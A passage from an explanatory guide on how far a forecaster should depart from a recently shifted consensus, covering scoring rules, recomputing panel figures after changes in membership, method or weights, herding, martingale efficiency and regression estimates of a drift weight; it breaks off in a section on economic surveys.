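# How far to depart from a forecast consensus that has recently shifted

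## What it means to depart from a consensus that has moved

A consensus forecast combines several forecasts of the same thing into a single figure, usually their average or median. Meteorologists use one to predict where a hurricane will go, and anyone who wants to know when advanced AI will arrive can look up the median answer of an expert panel. Averaging cancels some of the individual forecasts' errors, so a consensus is a good starting point. It also changes as news comes in, and a forecaster with her own view then has to decide how to interpret the change.

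Suppose a panel put the chance of some event by the end of 2030 at 30% last quarter and puts it at 40% now. A forecaster working alone arrived at 60%. What should she publish?

She has to judge whether the ten-point rise is evidence of where the panel will end up, or only of where it stands today. She also has to decide how far to move from the panel's figure toward her own 60%. These decisions are easy to confuse because, to her, a rise from 30% to 40% looks as if the panel is moving toward her view. She may then count the rise twice, as a reason to expect a further rise and as a reason to trust her own forecast more.

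### The terms

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same thing. It can come from one model run many times, from several models, or from several people, as with the panel. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for example, runs its model 51 times with small variations. *Jumpiness in ensemble forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) compares ECMWF's storm forecasts with those of the smaller British and American ensembles.

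The consensus combines the ensemble into one forecast. The simplest way is a plain average. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2023) lists the refinements that US hurricane forecasters use, such as weighting each model by its past performance or correcting its known biases. The choice between mean and median seems to matter little on average. Across the economic forecasting contests in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), the median was more accurate than the mean 50.4% of the time.

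Spread is how far the members of an ensemble lie from one another. Richardson and colleagues measure it as the members' average distance from their mean. In a well-tuned ensemble, that distance should match the average error of the mean over many cases. ECMWF's storm tracks come close to this, with both figures around 175 km five days ahead, measured sideways from the storm's path.

A revision is the change from one issue of a forecast to the next, both for the same target. The target can easily change between issues. If a panel forecasts whether an event will happen "by the end of 2030" in one quarter and "within five years" in the next, the difference between its forecasts is not a revision, because the two questions are different. Drift is a run of revisions in the same direction. The panel's move from 30% to 40% is one revision, so on its own it gives no evidence of drift.

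Forecasts can change a lot without drifting in one direction. Before Hurricane Laura reached Louisiana in August 2020, successive ECMWF ensembles flipped between the western and central Gulf coast as the likely landfall, while the American ensemble moved away from an early error on one side. To distinguish the two patterns, Richardson and colleagues divide the size of the net change from first forecast to last by the number of revisions, then subtract the result from the average size of the revisions. Four revisions of +5 give 5 − 20/4 = 0, which is pure drift. Revisions of +5, −5, +5 and −5 give 5 − 0 = 5, which is pure flip-flop.

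### What averaging gains

Three forecasters expect a project to take 10, 13 and 19 months. Their mean is 14. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (16 + 1 + 25)/3, which is coincidentally also 14. The table shows how accurate the mean is for three possible outcomes.

| Actual duration | Errors of the three forecasters | Their average squared error | Squared error of the mean | Forecasters the mean beats |
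|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 5, 2, 4 | 15 | 1 | all three |
| 22 months | 12, 9, 3 | 78 | 64 | two |
| 11 months | 1, 2, 8 | 23 | 9 | one |

In every row the mean's squared error is smaller than the forecasters' average by exactly 14, the variance. The reason takes a line of algebra. Write each forecast as the mean plus a deviation. Its squared error is then the mean's squared error, plus the squared deviation, plus a cross term proportional to the deviation. The deviations sum to zero, so the cross terms vanish in the average, which leaves

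squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of the members.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. It holds for any forecasters and any positive weights that sum to one, but not for the median. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a million identical networks contain no more information than one, and that the variance can be calculated before anyone knows the answer. Here the variance guarantees that the three forecasters' average squared error will be at least 14 whatever happens. A low variance doesn't guarantee a low error, since forecasters can agree and all be wrong.

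The last row of the table shows a limit that popular accounts of the "wisdom of crowds" tend to skip. The mean is never worse than the average member, but, as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the identity guarantees nothing beyond that, and the mean can be less accurate than most members on a given question. Over many questions it usually does better than most members because the ones who are more accurate than it keep changing. In the National Hurricane Center's record, the best single model for storm tracks changes almost every year, and consensus models have performed best since 2001, when the center brought explicit consensus models into its operational guidance. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* found the same pattern in an experiment with nearly 2,000 participants. The crowd's lead varied a lot from question to question, but the crowd was more consistent than individuals,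 so it did considerably better than they did over a full set of questions.

How much the mean gains also depends on where the errors fall. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* uses the term *bracketing* for two estimates that lie on different sides of the truth. The mean's error is then smaller than the judges' average error, even when error is measured as plain distance from the truth. When the project takes 22 months, all three forecasters are too low. Their average distance from the truth is 8 months and so is the mean's, so averaging gains nothing on that measure. In the paper's experiments, people often missed the benefit of averaging and assumed that the average of two estimates is no better than the average judge.

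More spread is not always better. If a forecaster who expects 40 months replaces the one who expects 19, the variance rises from 14 to 182, but the mean also moves from 14 to 21 months. If the project takes 15 months, the mean's squared error rises from 1 to 36. A consensus benefits from a member who is about as accurate as the others but wrong on different occasions.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues tested this on AI forecasters in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). They took 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five language models, with at most three from any one model. Grok 4 ranked only third when scored alone, but dropping it from the best team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping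 either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two make nearly the same predictions. The sample is small and the paper has no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the differences. By the same reasoning, the forecaster's 60% estimate is useful to the extent that she reached it independently of the panel.

### How to score a probability and a distribution

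The forecaster needs a score to learn whether 44% would have been a better answer than 40% or 60%. Yes/no forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event happens, 60% scores 0.16, 44% scores 0.31 and 40% scores 0.36. If it does not, the scores are 0.36, 0.19 and 0.16. On a single question, the best score goes to whoever leaned furthest in the right direction, so forecasters can be judged well only by their average over many questions.

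Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. In his example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of such a simple baseline, here about 55%.

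Brier worried about forecasters who write down something other than what they believe because the scoring rewards it. A score is *proper* if no other forecast gives a forecaster a better expected result than stating her real belief. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016), a set of training notes, gives an example of a score that is not proper. Take an event with a true chance of 40% and penalise the plain distance between forecast and outcome. An honest forecast of 40% has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, while a forecast of zero has an expected penalty of only 0.40, so the score rewards exaggeration. With squared distances, the expected penalty is 0.24 for the honest forecast and still 0.40 for the forecast of zero. Forecasting sites depend on scores being proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that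 Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is also proper and depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

Many questions ask for a date or a quantity, and the forecast is then a whole distribution. A panel's 40% for "by the end of 2030" is one point on such a distribution, and the same panel has some probability for 2028 and another for 2040. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the Brier score for "by this date" at every possible date and adds them all up. For an ensemble it has a simpler form that Richardson and colleagues use:

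The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of an ensemble is the average distance of its members from the outcome, minus half the average distance between members, where the second average counts every ordered pair and includes each member paired with itself.

With forecasts of 10, 13 and 19 months and an actual duration of 15, the members' average distance from the outcome is 3.67 months. Subtracting the second term, 2, gives a CRPS of 1.67 months. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the outcome, so forecasting only the mean, 14 months, would score 1, which is better. If the actual duration were 22 months, the distribution would score 6 and the single number 8. Keeping the spread scores slightly worse when the mean is close to the outcome and better when it is far off.

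Richardson and colleagues measure revisions with a closely related formula that replaces the outcome with a second ensemble. It responds to changes in spread as well as in the centre, so it detects when a panel has kept its median date but become much less sure of it.

### The two-step formula

The forecaster's two decisions become two numbers. Let C_before and C_now be the consensus at the last issue and at this one, and let M be her own estimate, formed as far as possible without looking at the consensus. She first settles on a base B, and then moves from it toward M to get the forecast F that she publishes:

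B = C_now + λ(C_now − C_before)

F = B + w(M − B)

The drift weight λ is the share of the last revision that she adds to the current consensus. At λ = 0 she uses the panel's latest figure. With a positive λ she extrapolates: she expects the panel to keep moving the same way, so she moves part of the way in advance. With a negative λ she follows only part of the revision because she thinks the panel overreacted. Hurricane forecasters sometimes do this on purpose, a practice they call continuity. Richardson and colleagues describe how these forecasters balance following changed model guidance closely against making a smaller change to avoid having to swing the forecast track back later. The past revisions of a consensus are the evidence for choosing λ.

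The own weight w is the fraction of the distance from the base to her own estimate that the forecaster moves. At w = 0 she publishes the base, and at w = 1 she ignores the panel. The right value depends on how accurate she is compared with the panel and on how strongly their errors are correlated.

In the opening case, λ = 0 and w = 0.2 give B = 40% and F = 40 + 0.2 × (60 − 40) = 44%. Other values of λ and w give the following forecasts.

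| | λ = −0.5 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| w = 0.2 | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| w = 0.5 | 47.5% | 50% | 52.5% |

λ matters more when she puts less weight on her own estimate. The difference between extrapolating half the revision and undoing half of it is eight points at w = 0.2 and five at w = 0.5. The table also shows 40% in two places, so a forecaster who publishes exactly the panel's figure may have no view of her own, or she may have discounted the revision and then moved back up toward her 60%.

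If her 60% already includes a guess that the panel will keep rising, a positive λ counts that guess twice. The formula can also give impossible probabilities near 0% or 100%. For example, a panel that moves from 80% to 95% has a base of 102.5% at λ = 0.5. Applying both steps to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and converting back to a probability at the end avoids this. In the opening case, this method also gives 44%.

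### Standing still

Last quarter, the panel was at 30%, the forecaster's own estimate was 60% and w was 0.2, so the formula gave 36%. The panel has since moved to 40%. If she leaves her published forecast at 36%, which she might describe as caution or as making no change, it goes from six points above the consensus to four points below it, even though she still believes 60%.

If w stays at 0.2, the only drift weight that produces 36% is λ = −1, which cancels the panel's revision completely. She may have a reason to cancel it, such as the panel recruiting new members between the two surveys while nobody on it changed their mind. If she has no such reason, she has still departed from the consensus, because she didn't look at the new survey. Her 36% is four points below the panel's 40%, on the side away from her own estimate, while the 44% she would have published at λ = 0 is four points above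 it.

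## Finding out why the consensus moved

A panel's figure can rise without anyone changing their mind if new members join or the panel switches from the median to the mean. The forecaster should find out what moved the figure before she chooses a drift weight. The table lists the usual causes and a check for each.

| Cause | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| New evidence | See whether members who answered both times moved, and whether something happened between the two issues that would explain it |
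| Members joined or left | Recompute both issues with only the members who answered both |
| Changed model or method | Apply one method to both sets of forecasts |
| Changed weights | Apply one set of weights to both sets of forecasts |
| Changed question or definition | Compare the wording, then restate one issue for the other's question |
| Sampling noise | Work out how far an ensemble of that size moves by chance |
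| One shared input | Look for members who don't use the input and see whether they moved |
| Copying | Compare what members forecast before and after seeing the consensus |

### Recomputing the old figure

She needs the members' individual forecasts from both quarters because the published figures alone don't let her separate the causes. She puts both quarters' forecasts on the same question, excludes anyone who answered only once, and combines the rest using the same method and weights. Any remaining change came from members revising their forecasts.

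Suppose the panel has five members and nobody joined or left. Last quarter they gave the event a 12%, 22%, 30%, 44% and 62% chance, and the organisers published the median, 30%. This quarter they answered 18%, 28%, 36%, 50% and 68%, and the organisers published the mean, 40%. Applying each method to both quarters gives four figures:

| | Last quarter's forecasts | This quarter's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
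| Median | 30% | 36% |
| Mean | 34% | 40% |

The members' new forecasts account for six points of the ten-point rise, whichever method is used, and the switch of method accounts for the other four, whichever quarter's forecasts are used. Only the six points are evidence, provided the members were responding to something real.

The two rows match because all five members moved by the same amount. If the most confident member had gone from 62% to 73%, the median would still have risen by six points, but the mean would have risen by seven. When the rows differ, she should use the row for the method the panel will use next time, because she would be extrapolating that series.

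The new level can be right even though four points of the rise came from the organisers' switch to the mean. They may have gone back through old surveys and found that the mean was more accurate on this kind of question. If she agrees with them, 40% is the better summary of what the panel thinks now, and she should start from it. But the switch happens only once, so those four points are no reason to expect a further rise. The other six might be, for instance if the members have only partly absorbed some news.

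She can keep the formula for the base and replace last quarter's published 30% with the recomputed 34%:

B = 40 + λ(40 − 34)

At λ = 0.5 the base is 43% instead of 45%, and at λ = −0.5 it is 37% instead of 35%. If she prefers the median, she can start from 36% and still add λ × 6. She should clean up the panel's earlier revisions in the same way before using them to choose λ, because a change of method looks like a large revision with no follow-up and would make real drift harder to see.

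A changed question needs the same treatment, and the change is easy to miss when the wording stays the same. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, asks economists for inflation in the current calendar year and the next one. In the last quarter of 1995 "next year" meant 1996, and one survey later it meant 1997. To follow the forecast for 1996, a forecaster has to compare the "next year" answers from 1995 with the "current year" answers from 1996. If a panel publishes whole probability distributions over dates, she can usually read off the probability for the original deadline. Without the distributions, she may be unable to restate the old answer, and then she knows the new forecast but not how much it was revised. Forecasts of advanced AI have also changed method between issues, which makes their movement harder to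 interpret.

### When the members change

In February 2008 the Philadelphia Fed announced that growth looked much weaker than it had three months earlier, "according to 50 forecasters". Their projection for the current quarter had fallen from 2.2% to 0.7%. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) point out in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* that only 42 of the 50 had also answered the earlier survey. Six others had dropped out and eight had joined, so at the extreme, the fall may partly reflect eight pessimists replacing six optimists.

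In their example, two forecasters expect 4% inflation and two expect 2%, so the average is 3%. If one of the low forecasters skips the next survey, the average rises to 3.3%, and if one of the high forecasters skips it, the average falls to 2.7%, even though none of the four has changed their mind.

The SPF has a lot of turnover. Between 1992 and 2006, about 34 forecasters answered each survey. A year later, about nine of them did not answer and about ten others did. Engelberg and colleagues compared the year-to-year change in the full panel's figures with the change among forecasters who answered both surveys. For the median inflation forecast, the two changes were almost identical. For uncertainty, measured as the width of the range holding the middle half of a forecaster's probability, they were sometimes in opposite directions. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, the continuing forecasters became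 more certain, while the full panel appeared to become less certain.

Another of their results helps explain this difference. Forecasters who were unusually uncertain in one survey tended to be unusually uncertain four years later, with a correlation of 0.55, while the four-year correlation for central forecasts was only 0.11. Replacing an uncertain forecaster with a confident one therefore tends to lower the panel's uncertainty for as long as the new member stays, whereas a high inflation forecast is a weaker guide to what the same person will forecast a few years later. In this survey, at least, turnover seems more likely to mislead a forecaster about the panel's uncertainty than about its median. Turnover can still affect the median, though. In early 2007 the Philadelphia Fed attributed part of a fall in its long-term inflation consensus to new members who expected lower inflation.

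Holding the membership fixed gets harder over long periods. In 2004 the bank's staff considered a panel of people who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found that nobody had. One way around this is to compute each quarter's change among the people who answered both that survey and the one before, then add up the changes.

Throwing out everyone who answered only once also loses information, and the people who left may have changed their minds the most. Engelberg and colleagues handle this by assuming that the unobserved revisions fell within the range of the observed ones. Suppose the opening panel publishes a mean, and four members answered both times and raised their forecasts by 1, 2, 4 and 5 points. A fifth member, who had said 15%, left, and a newcomer said 53%. The mean still goes from 30% to 40%, but the continuing members raised their forecasts by only three points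 on average. If the other two would each have raised theirs by between one and five points, the average rise across all six was between 2.3 and 3.7 points.

The newcomer may be as well informed as anyone else, in which case his 53% belongs in the consensus. As with the change of method, this is an argument about the level of the consensus. His arrival is not evidence that the other members are moving toward 53%.

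### When the weights change

The US National Weather Service starts many of its forecasts from the National Blend of Models, a consensus whose weights change constantly. NOAA's *National Blend of Models* lists several dozen inputs, from single runs of one model to the 50-member European ensemble. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, by Manikin and Rudack, explains how the blend combines them.

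For variables such as temperature and wind speed, the blend compares each model's forecasts over the past 60 to 120 days with an analysis, a best estimate of the actual weather at every point on a grid. It corrects each model's current forecast for its recent errors, then gives more weight to the models that have lately done well for that variable at that range. For visibility or the chance of rain, no analysis is good enough for this, so forecasters and researchers chose fixed "expert weights". Manikin and Rudack describe those choices as very subjective.

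The temperature forecast for Saturday can therefore move even if every model repeats its last forecast exactly. The blend has one more day of errors to learn from, and Saturday is also one day closer, so the weights for a four-day forecast replace those for a five-day forecast. A change in a weighted average splits into two parts:

change in consensus = sum of old weight × change in forecast + sum of change in weight × new forecast

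Suppose one model's forecast for Saturday goes from 30°C to 31°C and another's from 34°C to 35°C, while their weights go from 50% each to 25% and 75%. The consensus rises from 32°C to 34°C, with one degree due to the models' new forecasts and the other to the new weights. Only the rise due to the new forecasts might be worth extrapolating. The new weights may well improve the consensus, but they reflect how the models did over the past few months and add no new information about Saturday's weather.

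Recent weights may also make the forecast worse. Manikin and Rudack warn that in the first heat wave of the year, the blend corrects the models for errors they made in winter and spring, which can push already high temperatures even higher. A forecaster shouldn't assume that a consensus is at the right level just because its weights are recent.

A weather consensus can also move because its member models or its method change. Version 5.0 of the blend, which the developers scheduled for 21 April 2026, added higher-resolution European data and two AI weather models, and dropped an older American ensemble that they expected to be retired. It also changed how the blend produces a single wind forecast. The old version used the mean of the distribution, while the new one picks a percentile using past climate, so the same inputs can produce a different wind speed.

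In one snowfall case, the old version of the blend gave a single forecast above the 99th percentile of its own probability distribution at 777 of 8,309 sites, because it computed the two with different methods and weights. The new version did this at none of them. The developers could compare the versions because they ran both on the same case. This is the same approach as the panel recomputation, with the forecasts held fixed and the method changed. Upgrades to the weather models themselves are harder to undo, since she would need to rerun the old model on the new observations.

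### Chance and shared inputs

A small ensemble moves by chance. Suppose an event has a true chance p and nothing changes between two runs of an ensemble with n members. The share of members that predict the event will still differ between the runs, with a standard deviation of

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

This assumes that each run starts from fresh random variations. For p = 35%, the standard deviation of the change between two runs is about 15 points with 20 members, 12 with 30 and 10 with 50. In a 20-member ensemble, a rise from 30% to 40% means eight members predict the event instead of six, which could easily be chance. Even with 50 members, the rise is only about one standard deviation.

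The formula doesn't apply when the same panel answers twice, because its members aren't sampled anew each quarter. She can look at the individual revisions instead. In a panel of five, everyone going up six points is better evidence of a shift than one person going up thirty, though the mean rises by six either way.

Agreement among many members is less reassuring if they all rely on the same input. Most of the National Blend's corrections use a single analysis, and Manikin and Rudack trace most of the odd features in its output to odd features in that analysis. At weather stations the blend uses the stations' own observations instead, so the map has a bullseye around a station where its observations disagree with the analysis. Most forecasters won't have such an obvious sign, but they can look for a member who doesn't depend on the suspect input.

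When the forecasters are people, the input they share is often a news event. Nearly all the SPF forecasters who answered in both the third and fourth quarters of 2001 lowered their growth forecasts after the attacks of September 11. They had good reason to, but they were responding to one event, so their revisions weren't dozens of independent reasons to expect weaker growth.

If the forecaster and the panel read the same report last month, the panel's rise toward her 60% does very little to confirm it.

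### Copying and exaggeration

Members may also change their forecasts because other members changed theirs. Forecasters *herd* when they shift their published forecasts from what they believe toward the consensus. They *anti-herd* when they exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus.

Economic theory describes incentives both to stay too close to the consensus and to move too far from it. Clients who judge a forecaster's talent by comparing her forecasts with outcomes may take an unusual forecast as a sign that she is badly informed. If they expect her to report honestly, she does better by shading her forecast toward what everyone already believed. Once clients allow for this, the theory no longer predicts shading, but forecasts become less precise. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, a contestant gains little from being right along with twenty others, so contestants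 spread their forecasts too far apart.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, tested this on analysts who forecast company earnings. An honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low, whichever side of the consensus it is on. The test statistic is the average of two shares, the share of forecasts above the consensus that turned out too high and the share of forecasts below it that turned out too low. It should be about 0.5 for honest forecasters. If analysts shade their forecasts toward the consensus, both shares shrink and the statistic falls below 0.5. If they exaggerate their differences from the consensus, it rises above 0.5. For example, if 60% of the forecasts above the consensus are too high and 55% of those below it are too low, the statistic is 0.575.

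Bernhardt and colleagues designed the test to remain valid when analysts share information and when shocks hit a whole industry. They found that analysts anti-herd, overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information.

*Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) reached the opposite conclusion about analysts' stock recommendations. It found that share prices react more strongly when a new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer, and inferred that investors know analysts herd. Both results can be true, since an analyst might exaggerate an earnings forecast and still hesitate to be the only one recommending a sale. Jegadeesh and Kim's evidence is also less direct, because it rests on investors' reactions, not on whether the analysts were right.

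Seniority may matter too. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont used two decades of Business Week's year-end economic forecasts and found that forecasters make more radical and less accurate forecasts as they become older and more established. He takes this as a sign that they use forecasts to manage their reputations. Stark repeated the test on the SPF in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, and the results contradicted Lamont's. Stark argues that a methodological difference between the surveys could account for both results. Anonymity is one plausible explanation, since the SPF's data identify forecasters by number and a bold forecast there brings no publicity.

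The wider literature is no more settled. *Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists twenty studies of economic and business forecasters. Nine report anti-herding, seven report herding of some kind, and the other four have mixed or different findings. Clements then ran several tests on the SPF's inflation and growth forecasts from 1981 to 2013, and the results conflicted. A test of whether forecasters later move back toward the earlier consensus suggested that about 60% of them herd on inflation. A version of the Bernhardt test suggested that about half of them anti-herd.

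Clements shows that ordinary noise can make forecasters seem both to herd and to exaggerate. Say the consensus for inflation is 2.0%, and an economist who ignores other people's forecasts reports 2.6% because of a quirk in his model. By the next survey the quirk has gone and he reports 2.1%. He has moved toward the consensus, so he seems to herd. Inflation then comes in at 2.0%, so his first forecast was wrong in the direction away from the consensus, and he also seems to exaggerate. The one test that is robust to this kind of noise found herding or anti-herding in relatively few forecasters. Even that test can be wrong if forecasters see the state of the economy only through noisy signals, so Clements doesn't rule out copying.

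Copying is the hardest cause to detect from published forecasts, because panel members whose forecasts have moved closer together may have copied one another, read the same news, or corrected old mistakes. The cleanest check is to control what forecasters can see. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* randomises the information available to each person to separate herding from other influences in earnings forecasts. Few panels will do that, but some collect a first answer from each member before showing them the others' answers. The change in these first answers from one quarter to the next excludes any copying within the current round, though members may still remember last quarter's consensus.

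## When the last revision predicts the next one

After the forecaster removes the effects of changes in method and membership, part of the panel's rise remains. In the five-member example, it was six points, from a recomputed 34% to 40%. She then has to choose λ, the share of those six points to add to 40%. The natural starting value is zero. If the panel is what economists call efficient, meaning it makes full use of its information, its past revisions don't help predict its next one.

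### Why an efficient forecast has no predictable trend

Suppose 40% is the best probability anyone could give today, and a report is due next quarter. The report has a one-in-four chance of being favourable, which would raise the probability to 70%. Otherwise, the probability will fall to 30%. The expected probability next quarter is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40%, the same as today's. The two must be equal, because a panel that expected to be at 45% next quarter would already have reason to publish 45%.

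A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given what is known now, is its present value. The argument holds each time a forecast is issued, however the forecast reached its present value, so the last revision doesn't help to predict the next. Although the expected change is zero, a particular change can still be likely. In the example, the most likely change is a fall of ten points.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a starker example. A politician has three weeks until an election. Each week he has an even chance of making a gaffe, and any gaffe loses him the race. His chance of winning starts at 1/8, and if he makes no gaffes it rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. The forecast rises three times in a row, although it was correct each time. The reverse happens with questions about whether an event will occur by a deadline,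 where each quarter without the event lowers the probability a little. A single run of revisions in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a panel is slow to update.

The property holds for probabilities and means, but not for medians. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of taking 10 months and a 40% chance of taking 20 months. The median today is 10 months. Once the answer is known, the median will be either 10 or 20, with an average of 14, so it is expected to rise by four months even though nobody has made a mistake. A panel's published median dates can move this way whenever its distribution has a long tail on one side.

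*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turned the idea into a test that needs no data except the forecasts themselves. It calls a forecast weakly efficient if its revisions and errors are uncorrelated with its past revisions. A panel can pass that test and still lack important information. A forecaster who has that information may well be able to predict the panel's next revision, but she should use it in her own estimate and let λ reflect only what the past revisions show.

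### How far a forecast should move in total

The martingale property also fixes how much a forecast should move before the answer arrives. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For one step from p to a new probability p′,

expected movement = E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

because E[p′] = p. The expected fall in uncertainty over the same step is

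(p − p²) − (E[p′] − E[p′²]) = E[p′²] − p²

Expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty are equal at every step, so they are equal in total. A question that starts at 50% and resolves yes or no has an expected total movement of 0.25, whether the news comes all at once or in a hundred pieces.

Augenblick and Rabin check this with two coin tosses and the probability that both land heads. If the first toss is heads, the probability goes from 25% to 50% and then to 100% or 0%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a total of 0.0625. The average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75, the initial uncertainty.

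Over many questions, total movement divided by the total fall in uncertainty should be about 1. A higher ratio means the forecasts move too much for what the forecaster is learning, and a lower one means they move too little. In one of the paper's simulations, the ratio was 1.16 for a forecaster who gave each new signal 15% too much weight and 0.84 for one who gave it 15% too little.

She can learn very little from one question. The path 50%, 80%, 40%, 70%, 100% has a movement of 0.43, well above 0.25, but an efficient forecast could easily produce it. Augenblick and Rabin prove that an efficient forecast starting at 50% has less than a 5% chance of moving more than about 2.07 in total, and they think the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. She can't tell from a single question that a forecast moves too little, since an efficient forecast can reach the right answer in tiny steps. Their rule of thumb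 is to pool questions until the total movement is at least 3, which takes about 12 resolved questions that started at 50%, or 16 that started at 25%.

They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The ratio was 1.20, so the volunteers moved 20% too much. The same people tended to do this repeatedly. Among those who forecast most often, a person's excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had a ratio of 1.05 during sports matches. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, ran the test on a representative survey of people's wage expectations and found a ratio of 5.18. Random error in how people report a probability also adds movement, but to explain the 1.20, the volunteers' reports would have needed a standard deviation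 of about 13 points around a true belief of 50%. Brown and Chan think such error is unlikely to explain their result on its own.

For a forecast of a quantity, the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance. If a panel's distribution for a date has a standard deviation of four years, the squared movements of its mean should add up to about 16 by the time the event happens. Four moves of two years each would reach that total. Without the panel's published uncertainty, there is no way to judge whether a two-year move is large.

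The ratio mostly measures whether forecasts tend to fall back toward 50%, so it can't detect a mistaken revision that starts at exactly 50%. It doesn't give the forecaster a value for λ.

### The regression that gives λ

To estimate λ, she needs the panel's past forecasts on questions that have since been answered. For each one she records the last revision, r = C_now − C_before, and the later error, e = outcome − C_now. Then she fits a straight line:

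e = a + λr

The constant a is the panel's average bias. If she ignores it for the moment, her best guess for the outcome is C_now + λr, which is the formula for the base. The drift weight λ is therefore the slope of this regression, the covariance of the error and the revision divided by the variance of the revision. If outcomes have tended to be three points above the new consensus after six-point rises, λ is 0.5, and if they have tended to be three points below it, λ is −0.5.

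She can also estimate λ from the revisions alone. The forecast eventually reaches the outcome, so its error is the sum of all the revisions still to come. λ is the sum of the slopes from regressing each of those future revisions on the latest one. A panel that is slow to absorb news might follow a six-point rise with two more points next quarter, two-thirds of a point the quarter after, and so on, for a total of three points.

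### Noise makes λ negative

Chance and passing quirks also move a panel. Let P be the forecast the panel would publish without noise, which is a martingale. News moves P by an amount u with variance q between issues, and each published forecast is P plus fresh, independent noise n with variance s². Then

last revision = u + n_now − n_before

later error = (outcome − P_now) − n_now

The only term in both lines is n_now, and it has opposite signs, so the covariance is −s². The variance of the revision is q + 2s², because it contains the news and two lots of noise. This gives

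λ = −s²/(q + 2s²)

With q = 1 and s² = 0.5, λ is −0.5/2 = −0.25. The forecaster reverses a quarter of the six-point revision and starts from 38.5%.

However noisy the panel is, λ never falls below −0.5. In the extreme case of no news, the two issues are equally noisy readings of the same thing, and the best estimate from them is their midpoint, which corresponds to λ = −0.5. If the noise persists because the same members keep the same quirks, most of it cancels out of the revision and λ is closer to zero.

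For an ensemble that starts each run from fresh random variations, s² is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true chance and n is the number of members. If the true chance is 35% and real news typically moves it by ten points between runs, λ is about −0.35 with 20 members and −0.24 with 50.

### Scattered information makes λ positive

The opposite case arises when each member knows a little that the others don't. Five members expect a project to take 10 months, but it will take 20. Each then gets a private report, and the reports' estimates are 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months. The members know that any single report is unreliable. If the errors in the reports are typically as large as the news they contain, each member should move only halfway from 10 to their report's estimate. The new forecasts are 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 months, and the average is 15.

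The average has moved by five months and is still five months short of 20 months. Each member was right to be cautious with one report, but the errors in the five reports cancel out, so the panel as a whole had good evidence for 20.

In general, if each member moves a fraction G of the way to a private report and the errors average out,

last revision = G × (outcome − C_before)

later error = (1 − G) × (outcome − C_before)

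and dividing the second line by the first gives

λ = (1 − G)/G

With G = 0.5, λ is 1, so you add the whole revision again, which moves the forecast from 15 months to 20. The formula assumes a large panel. With only five members, the errors in the reports don't cancel completely, and the best λ over many projects would be about 0.67. For a single forecaster the best λ is zero, because she has already discounted her report by the right amount.

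Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, show that the same formula also holds if members check the news only occasionally but learn everything when they do. If a share G of them updates each quarter, the average again moves only a fraction G of the way to the up-to-date forecast. The forecaster can't tell from the average alone which of the two explanations is true, but she may not need to know to choose λ.

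The share of the news that is private matters more. If all five members had read the same report and moved halfway, the average would already reflect all the evidence, because there was only one report. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this, in which λ for the average falls as more of the members' information becomes public and its total quality stays fixed.

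### What economic surveys show

Economic forecasts are the best data for estimating λ, because some surveys have run every quarter for decades. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of his 51 tests successive revisions were positively correlated. But the correlation alone doesn't determine how much of the last revision to extrapolate.

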